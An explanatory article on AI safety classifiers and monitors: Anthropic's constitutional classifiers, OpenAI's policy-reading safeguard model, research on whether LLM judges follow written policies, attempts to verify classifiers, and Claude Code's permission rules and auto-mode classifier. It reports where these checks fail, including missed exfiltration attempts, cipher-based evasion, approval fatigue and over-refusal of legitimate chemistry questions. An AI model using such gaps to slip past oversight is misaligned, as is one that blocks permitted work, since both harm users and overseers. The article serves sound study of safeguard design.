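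Only Facebook and Instagram gave figures for all 24 official languages. X covered seven, and Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead. Facebook and Instagram also reported extensive automated moderation, but they marked no statements of reasons as fully automated. X marked almost all of its decisions as not automated, although it made them almost instantly.

Appeals provide some outside evidence of mistakes. According to the European Commission, users have appealed 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own procedures since the law took effect, and platforms have reversed 30% of them. The 30% figure isn't the classifiers' error rate, because people made some of the original decisions and users choose which ones to appeal.

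## Chatbot safeguards trained from written rules

The toxicity classifier that Dixon and colleagues studied had learned to treat the word "gay" as a warning sign, although nobody had written such a rule. Anthropic and OpenAI instead start with written rules about what a chatbot may and may not help with, then build a classifier to apply them. Anthropic trains its classifier on examples generated from the rules, while OpenAI has released a model that takes the rules as input for each decision. People can read and criticise these rules, as they can with the rubrics used to score answers, but how the rules are interpreted in a particular case still depends on a trained model.

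### From a written list to a classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's method. The written rules, called a constitution, list forbidden and allowed topics. The published example covers chemical weapons and refers to the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty that sorts chemicals into schedules. Schedule 1 contains warfare agents and other substances with few peaceful uses, and Schedule 2 contains less dangerous ones, some of which industry needs. The constitution forbids help with acquiring, producing or using Schedule 1 chemicals as weapons, and with evading the controls on either schedule.

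The allowed list is much longer. It includes the chemistry of baking, high-school laboratory work and the properties of cleaning products. It also includes harmful topics unrelated to chemistry, such as ransomware, because this classifier is meant only to stop chemical weapons.

A language model not trained to refuse requests then writes questions on each topic, with harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes any refusals. Software produces more examples by translating and rewording the existing ones. Finally, Sharma and colleagues train two classifiers on the results and on ordinary harmless conversations. Both classifiers start from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model.

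One classifier screens the user's message, and another screens the chatbot's answer as it appears. After every token (a word or part of a word), the second classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a threshold.

The allowed list helped the classifiers catch harmful content as well as spare harmless users. Adding examples generated from it improved detection by over 40%. Without those examples, the classifiers probably gave innocent chemistry questions high scores, so the threshold had to be set high to limit false alarms, and more harmful content went undetected.

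### One rule on its way to a verdict

One written rule forbids helping anyone evade export controls on any Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 chemical. The allowed list includes a matching topic, evading export controls on animals, to show the classifier where the rule stops. If a dye maker asks how to ship a Schedule 2 chemical abroad without the required licence, the rule forbids an answer even though nobody is planning a weapon.

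The rule's meaning can first change when the language model writes examples of it. If most of the examples involve smugglers and nerve agents, the classifier may learn to respond to talk of weapons and make little use of the schedules. The labels can also be wrong, because each example is labeled by the topic it was meant to illustrate. A harmless question about export paperwork may therefore be labeled forbidden. Sharma and colleagues left one source of examples out of the training data for the chemical-weapons classifiers because its supposedly harmless questions were too close to the forbidden topics.

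The starting model's earlier training also affects how well the classifier works. Classifiers built on a version of Haiku already trained to avoid harm did worse than classifiers built on the raw model. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the earlier training conflicted with their definition of harm, for instance by teaching the model that all talk of explosives is harmful.

When the input classifier runs, it receives an instruction with each message, but not the constitution. The instruction covers information that "could be useful for causing widespread harm via chemical weapons" and doesn't mention schedules or export controls. The dye maker's question hardly fits that description. The instruction also includes a rule, missing from the published lists, to flag any attempt to teach the chatbot a cipher, whatever the cipher hides.

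The last step is to choose a threshold, the score at which the system blocks a message. Sharma and colleagues chose thresholds that caught as many harmful test requests as possible while keeping false alarms below set limits, such as 5% of single messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Whether the system blocks the dye maker therefore depends partly on the scores it gives other people's unrelated messages.

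A classifier's output can also be less detailed than the rules behind its training. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an open classifier built in a similar way, from a constitution with 2,416 harmful subcategories. These determine which training examples to write, but the finished model returns only "safe" or "unsafe" and one broader category. Someone appealing a verdict therefore can't tell which subcategory was the problem.

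### False alarms and computing cost

Anthropic's first prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, its chatbot website, which made it useless as a product. The later chemical-weapons classifiers raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. They added 23.7% to the cost of running the chatbot.

Chemists are blocked more often than that average. In 1,000 everyday conversations about chemistry, the chatbot itself refused 3.6% and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, but 26% of those in GPQA, a graduate-level exam. The allowed list mentions high-school chemistry several times, while much graduate chemistry seems to be on neither list. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of detection,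 so Sharma and colleagues expect the problem to shrink as models improve.

### The 2026 successor

The original output classifier evaluated the chatbot's answer without the user's question. But a sentence like "Heat it gently for an hour" could be part of a soup recipe or of instructions for making something harmful, depending on the question. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the separate input and output classifiers with one that evaluates the answer together with the conversation. This increased the safeguard's compute use by 50%, so they looked for other ways to reduce it.

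Cunningham and colleagues first used a classifier that needs little compute to screen all traffic and pass only the suspicious tenth to one that needs more. They then replaced the first classifier with a probe, which is little more than a weighted sum of numbers that the chatbot already computes while writing its answer. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, they estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. In the final system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, and a formula combines the two scores.

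| System | Computing cost (last generation = 100) | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Last generation, separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for question and answer together | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then expensive one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The paper's headline 40-fold saving compares the new system with the most expensive one in the table. Compared with the previous generation, the saving is about 29-fold. If that generation still added 23.7% to the chatbot's running cost, the new system would add less than 1%.

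The drop in refusals is smaller than it first appears. Cunningham and colleagues measured a refusal rate of 0.05% in shadow mode on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, and they compare it with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported for the previous generation. But their own version of the previous generation refused only 0.073%, so on that comparison refusals fell by about a third. The final system also refuses slightly more than an intermediate version that used more compute. Adversarial testers found weaknesses in both generations, but fewer per attempt in the newer one.

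The probe can be a further step away from the written rules. In the main experiments, Cunningham and colleagues trained it to imitate the scores of a larger classifier, which had itself learned from the generated examples. Training it on the original labels worked about equally well, so the extra copying did little damage on average, but the average doesn't show the effect on the export rule. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. Because it uses the internal numbers of one chatbot, developers have to train a new probe for each new model.

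### A model that reads the policy each time

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) states that a conventional classifier "never actually sees the safety policy" and has to infer it from labelled examples. gpt-oss-safeguard, which anyone can download, takes both the policy and the content as input, writes out its reasoning and then gives a verdict. A gaming forum could give it a policy against posts about cheating, and a shop could give it one against fake reviews. In the export example, the model would have the whole rule, including its schedules, when it judged the dye maker's question.

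OpenAI first built an internal version called Safety Reasoner, which it trained on policy-labelling tasks and rewarded for matching human experts' judgments.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which models had to apply several policies at once. An answer counted as right only if the verdict under every policy was right. The larger open model was right 46.3% of the time, the smaller one 43.6%, and Safety Reasoner 52.2%. With ten policies and independent errors, a model that was right 92.6% of the time on each policy would also score about 46%. A website that uses a single policy would care more about per-policy accuracy, but this can't be calculated from the 46.3% without knowing the number of policies and whether errors cluster.

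### Cost, accuracy and speed

Reading a policy and reasoning about it takes a lot of computation. In some recent launches, OpenAI has used up to 16% of total computing power on safety reasoning, which adds 19% to the computation used for everything else. Anthropic's first deployable classifiers added 23.7%, and their successor probably adds far less than either.

To save money, OpenAI uses small conventional classifiers to select content in sensitive areas such as biology, and runs Safety Reasoner only on what they select. The written policy therefore has no effect on anything the small classifiers miss. Safety Reasoner sometimes runs in the background, so a user may see content before it has classified it.

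OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still be more accurate than a model that reasons from the policy. Similarly, Sharma and colleagues found that their trained classifiers caught more, refused less and cost less than Claude 3.5 Sonnet following written instructions. However, Sonnet had only short instructions, not the full constitution, and no special training in reading policies. The comparison is also nearly two years old, so it is weak evidence about today's models that reason from a policy.

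A model that reads the policy with each message has the great advantage of being quick to update, since an edit takes effect as soon as the next message arrives. Anthropic's classifiers take longer because the company has to generate new examples, retrain them and reset their thresholds, though this is still much faster than paying people to label thousands of conversations. But a model that reads the policy can receive a new version and still give the same verdicts.

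The policy reader also gives reasons for its verdicts, whereas Anthropic's classifiers return only a score. OpenAI warns that the written reasoning can include language that doesn't reflect the policy the model was asked to interpret. A developer can use the reasoning to find misunderstandings, but the stated reasons aren't always what produced the verdict, even when they sound sensible.

### Do the verdicts follow the text?

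Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested whether models apply a written policy by changing its definition of "unsafe". They gave 13 models, including the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard, requests in four languages. One altered definition classed any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sex as unsafe. Another classed even neutral information about sensitive topics as unsafe. Under the new definitions, more than 15% of the verdicts should have changed, but on average only about 5% did. The models were about as accurate with no definition as with the standard one, so a high score on an ordinary test doesn't show that a model is applying the policy.

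The models could follow strange instructions. Most made no mistakes when the only forbidden topic was ball sports, but some, including the Claude models, misjudged 15–45% of the items that were really harmful but had nothing to do with ball sports. Alloula and colleagues then kept the altered safety definitions but called the two classes "1" and "2", with no mention of safety, and the number of changed verdicts more than doubled. The models had evidently understood much of the definition before, but the word "unsafe" made them fall back on what they had learned in training. These are averages over 13 models, and two of the three specialised safety models also did badly on the sports test, so a developer would have to test the particular model in use.

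Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, found that models respond much more to some policy changes. They asked models to judge records of AI agents' actions under a strict policy and then a lenient one. Between 32% and 71% of verdicts changed, and only one of the 516 changes went in the wrong direction. This doesn't necessarily contradict Alloula and colleagues, who asked models to reverse themselves on particular topics, because a model can follow a lenient policy by becoming less strict about everything. A model can also change its verdicts in the right direction but by the wrong amount. DeepSeek-V3.2 changed 70.5% of its verdicts and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 32%, on samples of the same size from the same collection.

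Weng and colleagues also reworded the policy, and three people confirmed that each version kept the original meaning. Some verdicts change even when a model gets the identical text twice, so the researchers subtracted that share, which ranged from 0.7% to 6.8%. After the subtraction, moving the exceptions to the front still changed up to 9.1% of verdicts. Their figures show that models react much more strongly to changes in meaning than to rewording, although the researchers conclude that the two reactions are comparable in strength. A larger model, GPT-5.6-sol, showed no extra changes from rewording, but it still gave inconsistent verdicts on 6.3% of repeated inputs.

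The most direct test of whether a rule causes a verdict is to delete the rule. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) took content that broke a policy and removed only the rules it broke, so that the correct verdict became "safe". DynaGuard-8B, a model trained to apply written policies, switched to "safe" in only 36% of cases. In the rest, it apparently flagged content that no remaining rule forbade. The general-purpose Qwen3-4B switched in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned first. Some of Qwen's advantage without reasoning may come from a general tendency to answer "safe", since it was much worse than DynaGuard at finding violations under the full policy. Shuffling the rules, which doesn't change their meaning, cut DynaGuard's accuracy from 81.7% to 74.2%.

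A model can also go on approving something that a new rule forbids, as happened in the data-retention test by Hu and colleagues.

### What the written text still guarantees

The written rules are a fixed text that people can read, argue about and compare with last month's version, which they can't do with learned weights. People can also test the filter by labelling new cases according to the rules and counting how often the filter's verdicts differ from those labels, but the rules don't guarantee the verdict on any particular message.

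Anthropic's training penalises the classifier for disagreeing with the labels on its examples, so if the examples misrepresent a rule, the classifier learns to misapply it. OpenAI's method rewards a model for agreeing with experts. Where the policy matches the usual idea of harm, a model could earn the same reward without using the policy. Developers can make this harder by pairing the same content with different policies that require opposite verdicts. Li and colleagues partly do this by varying the list of rules between training examples, and they also require their model to name the rule that the content breaks. Developers can check the named rule, but a model can still reach its verdict first and find a matching rule afterwards.

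The developers answer that a narrow rule would be less useful, even if it were executed exactly. A program that blocked every message naming a Schedule 1 chemical would block harmless users, such as history students, and miss requests that didn't name the chemical. A trained classifier can recognise rewordings and translations that nobody listed. OpenAI adds that a model that reads the policy can deal with a new kind of harm before anyone has collected enough examples to train a classifier.

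Sharma and colleagues also argue that a filter doesn't have to catch everything to stop someone from building a weapon. An amateur would need correct, detailed help with many steps. Suppose there are 50 steps, and the filter lowers the chance of getting each one right from 95% to 77%. The chance of completing all 50 falls from 7.7% to about two in a million. They present this only as an illustration, because it treats the steps as independent. In practice, a way of asking that gets past the filter once may well work again, and people can recover from some mistakes.

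That is a good argument for broad coverage when harm requires a long series of answers. It is weaker when a single answer is enough, and it doesn't address the people the filter wrongly blocks. Even if a chemistry student convinces the developers that the allowed list covers her question, they can't correct the verdict just by pointing to the list. They have to retrain the classifier or reword the policy, then check whether the verdict has changed.

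## Attempts to prove that a text classifier enforces its rules

A developer can test whether a chatbot's filter follows its written policy by deleting a rule and counting how many verdicts change, but this covers only the messages someone tries. A proof could cover every message in a stated range. Reluplex produced proofs of this kind for small neural networks designed for aircraft. Researchers have since sought similar proofs for text classifiers, but so far they have proved statements about a small part of a classifier or about averages, under conditions that are hard to check for text.

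### Why the methods for small networks don't carry over

Reluplex works on the aircraft networks because they are made of linear pieces. Text classifiers are usually transformers, the design behind modern language models, and transformers also use exponentials and divisions. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026) explains that linear arithmetic can't represent these steps exactly. The usual substitute is bound propagation, which Vertovec and colleagues used to compute limits on the outputs of barrier networks. Bound propagation never certifies a false claim, but it can fail to certify a true one when the limits are too loose.

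If a network computes x − x for a number x between 0 and 1, the answer is always 0, but a program that stores only the range of each number treats the two x's as unrelated and computes a range of −1 to 1. Better methods track some of the ways numbers depend on each other, but errors still build up over many layers. In *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026), a more careful method gave tighter limits than bound propagation on all 5,760 units tested, and the limits were at least twice as tight on 96% of them. It took a median of 10 to 22 seconds per unit, while bound propagation took less than a second.

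Model size is also a problem. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tested its method on synthetic transformers with up to 265,000 parameters, and the largest took about 54 seconds per input. The method also worked on BERT-tiny, a miniature language model, but only for very small changes. Llama-3.1-8B, an ordinary open model, has about 30,000 times as many parameters as the largest synthetic transformer.

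Even with a fast enough program, researchers would need a claim to prove. A claim about aircraft can cover every distance from 10,000 to 11,000 feet, because an intruder could be at any of them. Sentences have no such in-between values. A program can turn a sentence into an embedding and draw a small ball around it, but almost no point in the ball corresponds to a sentence. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues call this the embedding gap in *NLP Verification* (2024). They found that a small ball contains few sentences besides the original, and that enlarging it to include more makes it harder to verify.

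Generating several rewordings of a sentence and drawing a box around their embeddings gave better results. One example is a chatbot that must admit to being a machine, however the user asks. A language model reworded "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" as a question about whether someone enjoys conversation, which has nothing to do with being human. If that rewording falls inside the box, a successful proof guarantees that the classifier will misclassify it.

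### A box around known harmful texts

In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) avoided these problems by checking only the classifier's last step. By then the transformer has turned the text into a list of numbers, x. The last layer multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and a constant b to get z, and converts z into a score between 0 and 1 using the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Kezins and colleagues ran known harmful texts through the classifier, recorded x for each, and drew a box around the results, with a lower limit lᵢ and an upper limit uᵢ for each number. If every point in the box scores above the threshold, they have a certificate, a proof that covers the whole box.

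They don't have to try every point, because a higher z always gives a higher score. To find the lowest z in the box, they take the lower limit where the weight is positive and the upper limit where it is negative:

z = Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b

Suppose x has two numbers, with weights 2 and −1, and b is 0.5. The box runs from 1 to 2 for the first number and from 0 to 3 for the second. The first term is the smaller of 2 and 4, and the second is the smaller of 0 and −3, so

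z = 2 − 3 + 0.5 = −0.5

This gives a score of about 0.38. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier classifies the point (1, 3) as harmless, so the box fails. If the second number went up only to 2, the lowest z would be 0.5 and the lowest score 0.62, and the box would pass.

Kezins and colleagues trained three classifiers, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and built boxes from 10,000 harmful texts in ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written hate speech. They tried both a single box rotated to fit the data closely and several smaller boxes around clusters of similar texts. They also tried two thresholds, one that balanced misses against false alarms and one low enough to catch all 100 harmful texts in a test set. Every configuration failed because the boxes included a point that the classifier scored as harmless.

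### What a failed box means

A box can fail even if no harmful text gets through. In the example, the box fails where the first number is lowest and the second is highest, but perhaps no text produces that combination. GPT-2 uses 768 numbers, and the worst point in its box sets all of them to their least favourable limits at once. Nobody can turn such a point back into text to check whether any text produces it.

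Kezins and colleagues respond that the misses are real, because some of the harmful texts inside the boxes score far below the thresholds. The lowest scores were 0.070 for BERT, 0.002 for GPT-2 and 0.003 for Llama. This is good evidence that the classifiers miss harmful texts, but it makes the single-box test redundant. A box around all 10,000 texts includes the missed texts, so it was bound to fail, and running the classifier on them all would have revealed the same misses. The smaller boxes' failures are less clear-cut, because the clustering method can leave out unusual texts, so the failures might come from corners that contain no texts.

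Even if a box had passed, its certificate would cover only texts that fall inside it. Kezins and colleagues measured how many new texts would do so by building boxes from 9,900 harmful texts and testing them on another 100. The single box for GPT-2 contained 83% of the new texts, but the one for Llama contained only 23%, and splitting it into smaller boxes raised this to 28% at most. They conclude that harmful texts are spread over a much wider region in Llama than in GPT-2.

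Some of the difference may come from the number of dimensions. By the ranking argument behind conformal calibration, a new text has about a 2 in 9,901 chance of falling outside the range of the earlier texts on any one dimension. If the dimensions were independent, a new text would land inside a box with GPT-2's 768 dimensions 86% of the time, but inside one with Llama's 4,096 dimensions only 44% of the time. The Llama classifier was the hardest of the three to certify, although it was also the most accurate, catching all 100 harmful texts in its test.

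The certificate also doesn't cover the transformer that produces the numbers. If someone rewords an insult and the new version falls outside the box, the certificate no longer applies. A developer has to run the transformer on a text to find out whether it is inside, and computing the actual verdict then takes almost no extra work. The box represents 10,000 examples of hate speech rather than a written policy, so a certificate wouldn't cover help with weapons, for instance.

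### Certificates based on bell curves

Kezins and colleagues also calculated a weaker, probabilistic certificate. They fitted one or more multidimensional bell curves to the harmful texts' numbers. Because z is a weighted sum of those numbers, each bell curve for x gives a bell curve for z with a known mean and spread. The certificate is the share of the resulting distribution of z above the threshold.

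Suppose z has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. A threshold of 0.5 corresponds to z = 0, half a standard deviation below the mean, so the certificate is 69%. Lowering the threshold to 0.13 moves the cut-off to z = −1.9 and raises the certificate to 93%.

| Classifier | Harmful test texts caught, balanced threshold | Certificate, balanced threshold | Certificate, cautious threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
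| GPT-2 | 85% | 90% | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| BERT | 86% | 55% | 100% |

BERT's 55% is the share of the fitted curve that lies above the threshold. It differs from the share of harmful texts that BERT caught in the test, which was 86 out of 100. The 55% applies to real texts only if they follow the curve.

Llama's results suggest that its fitted curve doesn't describe the test texts. Its two thresholds both equal the lowest score among the 100 harmful test texts. If 20% of harmful texts really scored below that threshold, the chance that none of the 100 did would be 0.8¹⁰⁰, or about 2 in 10 billion. So either the curve fits badly or the test texts differ from those used to fit it. A bad fit is plausible, because Llama has so many dimensions that Kezins and colleagues had to ignore correlations between them. BERT's 100% doesn't guarantee that it catches every harmful text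 either, because one of the texts used to fit its curve scored 0.070, below the cautious threshold of 0.13.

### A bound from reserved data

In *A Domain-Agnostic Scalable AI Safety Ensuring Framework*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) accept that the classifier will make mistakes and try to limit their effect. A user sets a limit, for example that at most 1% of answers may be harmful. The chatbot writes 16 candidate answers, and a smaller model labels each one harmful or harmless. The system may use a candidate only if the estimated probability that it is harmful, given its label, is within the limit. If no candidate qualifies, the system gives a standard refusal.

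To estimate this probability, Kim and colleagues reserve examples whose correct labels they know. Suppose the classifier labels 5% of the harmful examples and 90% of the harmless ones as harmless, and 10% of all candidates are harmful. By Bayes' rule, the share of harmful answers among those labelled harmless is

(0.05 × 0.1) / (0.05 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.6%

so the system may use them.

Conformal calibration needs fresh examples, but here the reserved examples also influence the classifier's training, so it may do better on them than on new ones. Kim and colleagues compensate with a margin, ξ. They count a harmful example as slipping through if any output within ξ of the classifier's real output would have let it through. In the denominator, they count an example as labelled harmless only if every output within ξ would give that label. Suppose the margin raises the 5% in the numerator to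 8%, and lowers the 5% and 90% in the denominator to 3% and 85%. The bound is then

(0.08 × 0.1) / (0.03 × 0.1 + 0.85 × 0.9) = 1.04%

and the system has to refuse.

Their theorem guarantees the bound if ξ is large enough. The required size depends on how sharply the classifier's output can change between similar inputs and how well the reserved examples represent real use. In the chatbot experiment, they set ξ to 200,000 divided by the number of reserved examples, so the margin shrinks as that number grows. The formula alone doesn't show that the margin is large enough for a particular classifier.

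The theorem also requires the reserved examples to be close to the real inputs, which an attacker will try to prevent. And the user has to supply the overall share of harmful candidates. Raising this share from 10% to 30% in the first calculation raises the result from 0.6% to 2.3%, although the classifier hasn't changed.

Even when all these conditions hold, the bound limits only the average rate of violations across all requests. A chatbot could stay within a 1% limit while giving harmful answers to nearly every request in a rare language. In the experiment, which used small language models as both chatbot and classifier, violations stayed below every limit tested. What counts as harmful depends on the labels, though, and these came from another trained model. The result is evidence that the method works on similar requests, as judged by that model.

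Another theorem gives an upper limit on how much reserved data is needed to keep both kinds of error below α. Assuming the classifier can learn any pattern, the limit is A × α^(−n), where A is a constant and n is the number of dimensions in the input. Halving α multiplies this limit by about 1,000 if n is 10, and by about 10²³¹ if n is 768. The amount actually needed may be far smaller, but the theorem doesn't give developers a usable figure for text.

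### Gates for systems that modify themselves

Researchers can also try to prove that a change to a model is safe, rather than that the model handles every text correctly. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, Scrivens (2026) considers a system that keeps proposing changes to its own parameters and a gate that accepts or rejects each one. The gate should keep accepting safe changes indefinitely, while the expected total of accepted unsafe changes stays finite. A constant error rate makes this impossible. For example, a gate that accepts 1% of unsafe changes has only a 0.7% chance of stopping 500 of them in a row.

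A classifier gate can reduce its error rate by becoming stricter, but it then rejects more safe changes too. Scrivens proves that such a gate will accept only a finite number of safe changes on average, under these assumptions:

- Safe and unsafe changes overlap, so that any region containing some of the safe ones also contains some of the unsafe ones. A further condition limits how much more common a kind of change can be among the safe ones.
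- The error rate at step n falls at least as fast as 1/n^p, for some p above 1. If it falls more slowly but still has a finite total, the best classifier may meet both goals.
- Parameters vary continuously, and the mix of proposed changes stays the same over time.

Scrivens also calculates a ceiling for a fixed number of steps. Suppose the scores of safe and unsafe changes follow bell curves one standard deviation apart, and the gate may accept an average of one unsafe change in total. Over 100 steps, this allows a 1% error rate, and the gate accepts 9.2% of safe changes, or about nine. Over a million steps, it accepts about 87 safe changes. Scrivens says this ceiling does not depend on the assumption that the mix stays the same, but the calculation uses the same two curves at every step.

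The alternative is a gate based on a proof, starting from parameters that have passed a full safety check by a margin m. If L is the most the system's behaviour can change per unit of change in the parameters, any parameter change smaller than m/L is safe. For a simulated robot controller with 240 parameters, m was 0.326 and L was 44.57, so the gate accepted changes smaller than 0.0073. The proof assumes that L is correct and covers only the scenarios in the safety check.

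Comparing the two theorems is a problem because the proof gate is also a yes-or-no rule applied to parameters, and the theorem about classifiers covers every such rule. That theorem assumes that safe and unsafe changes overlap everywhere, so any region containing safe changes also contains unsafe ones. But the proof gate accepts a region that contains only safe changes. Wherever the gate works, the overlap assumption is therefore false for the full set of parameters, and the theorem doesn't rule out a classifier that accepts the same region. The theorem can still apply to classifiers that receive only a summary of the parameters, if safe and unsafe changes look alike in that summary. The advantage of a proof is that it establishes for developers that the region is safe, which training a classifier doesn't do.

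In a companion paper, *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026), Scrivens tested 18 classifier gates on the robot controller, and all failed. Most had a roughly constant error rate, which breaks the limit on unsafe changes however good the classifier is. The proof gate also had an easier task, because it judged changes about 30 times smaller. A typical change in the classifiers' test had a length of about 0.155, which is 21 times the proof gate's limit, and the proof gate would have accepted fewer than one in a million such changes. It accepted all 500 of the small changes, but this result doesn't distinguish it from a gate that accepts every change.

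To make larger changes, the system can repeat the full safety check at a new point and continue from there. Scrivens tried this with a simulated robot arm that had to avoid obstacles. Four of five runs had no unsafe acceptances, but the fifth had six in 400 checks. At least one of the theorem's conditions must have failed, most likely the one on L, which Scrivens estimated from samples.

Scrivens also estimated L for Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, and used ten hostile prompts as the full safety check. The gate accepted 158 of 200 training steps, and the model passed all 42 repeat checks. In another run, which used 50 prompts in the check, the model failed 20 of the 49 repeat checks and was unsafe at the end. The gate still accepted about the same share of steps because it measures only how far the parameters have moved. The margin in this experiment appears to be the share of prompts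 the model handles safely. That share changes in jumps, so it has no finite L, and the theorem may not apply to it.

*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) uses a program that tries every case up to a set size to prove only five rules, all about when its gate accepts a new version. It treats its results on the learned parts as measurements, and repeats its checks at each release because it has no proof that later versions will pass. The five proofs apply to a model of the gate, and the code that runs could differ from that model.

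## Coding agents: permission rules and prompts replaced by a classifier

Companies already use text classifiers to decide what AI agents may do, although nobody has proved that such a classifier enforces its written rules. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the language model Claude reads a project, edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. A mistaken command can delete a colleague's work or publish a password, so Claude Code originally asked the user before most edits and commands. Since August 2026, a classifier has made many of those decisions by default.

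Whether the classifier should allow a command depends on what the user has authorised, which users rarely spell out. The same command to delete an old copy of some code may be correct if the user asked for it and harmful if the copy belongs to someone else.

### Permission lists and approval prompts

The original safeguard combined rules enforced by ordinary code with prompts answered by a person. Each rule denies a tool or a pattern of command text, allows it, or requires Claude Code to ask first. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and stops at the first match. Suppose a company denies every command that begins with `aws`, the program for controlling Amazon's cloud services, and a programmer allows `aws s3 ls`, which only lists stored files. Claude Code still blocks `aws s3 ls`, because an allow rule can't make an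 exception to a deny rule.

Like a moderator's word list, these rules are predictable, and no argument from Claude can change their result. But a program can often be started in more than one way, and a deny rule blocks only the commands it matches. Anthropic therefore warns that such a rule isn't a security boundary. It recommends a sandbox for limits that don't depend on a command's text, because there the operating system restricts which files and network addresses the command can reach.

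If no rule decides whether an action is allowed, a prompt shows it to the user, who approves or rejects it. This guarantees that a person agreed to the action, but not that they read it. People who answer dozens of prompts a day tend to stop paying attention, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, reports that users accepted 93% of prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

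If only one prompt in 100 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99%, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Users' efforts to avoid the prompts are better evidence. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written their own allow rule for shell commands (commands typed to the operating system), and many of these rules permitted any command or any Python program. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips nearly all prompts. For many users, then, auto mode didn't replace careful review.

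### What auto mode changed

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced the new mode on March 24 as a preview for one subscription plan. It became available to all users in July, and from August 14 new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans started in it. Recent versions start in auto mode on every plan when someone uses Claude Code in a terminal or in the VS Code editor. Anthropic's current documentation gives the order in which the program handles each action:

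1. Code applies the deny, ask and allow rules.
2. Code approves actions that only read, and edits to files in the project folder.
3. The classifier decides on almost everything else, including most shell commands and network requests.

Deny rules, ask rules and narrow allow rules, such as permission to run a project's tests, carry over into auto mode. Claude Code sets aside allow rules broad enough to let almost any program run, including blanket access to the shell and permission to run any Python script or start other agents. It restores them when the user leaves auto mode. In March, Anthropic conceded that any list of overly broad rules would be incomplete. A narrow rule can also approve a harmful variant of a harmless command before the classifier receives it. Users can change a setting so that the classifier reviews shell commands even if an allow rule matches them.

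Most file reads and ordinary edits inside the project never reach the classifier. Anthropic exempts edits for speed, and programmers can usually inspect and undo them with version control, which keeps a history of the files. The classifier does review changes to a few protected files, such as Claude Code's own settings. Separate code looks for commands that would delete a home folder or a whole disk. When it recognises one, it asks the user, and it denies the command if nobody answers within two minutes. Anthropic notes that this check can miss some commands.

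Code also limits what happens when the classifier fails or keeps blocking. If the classifier returns no usable verdict, Claude Code denies the action. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it goes back to asking the user. Neither rule depends on the classifier being accurate.

### Rules in code and rules in prose

Anthropic's August announcement describes "hard denies", actions that the classifier "is designed to never approve". The built-in example is sending code or secrets to an outside destination. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, a hard deny is a sentence in ordinary English that the classifier reads, unlike a deny rule, which is a pattern that code checks before the classifier runs.

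| Rule | What applies it | What can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Deny rule | Code | Nothing, if an administrator sets it centrally |
| Ask rule | Code | The user's answer to the prompt |
| Hard deny | The classifier | No request or exception, according to its instructions |
| Soft deny | The classifier | A written exception, or a request that names the exact action |
| Limit stated in conversation | The classifier | A later message from the user |

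A hard deny is therefore unconditional only in that its instructions allow no exceptions. The classifier still has to recognise when the rule applies. In a March test, before Anthropic announced hard denies, the classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to exfiltrate data. The current rate may be lower, but an instruction can't guarantee that it is zero.

Limits stated in conversation are even less secure. If a user writes "don't push", meaning that Claude shouldn't upload its changes, the classifier should block uploads until the user lifts the ban. But Claude Code shortens long conversations to save space, which may remove the message. For a hard guarantee, Anthropic recommends a deny rule.

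Users can read and edit the prose rules, as they can the policies that some classifiers read before judging a chatbot's answers. But a programmer's own exception can override a soft deny written by the company.

### A fast check and a slower one

In the March design, the classifier was the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6, which judged each action in up to two stages. The first was a fast check that answered yes or no without reasoning and had instructions to block when in doubt. If it flagged an action, the same model judged the action again, this time reasoning first. Claude Code blocked the action only if both checks flagged it.

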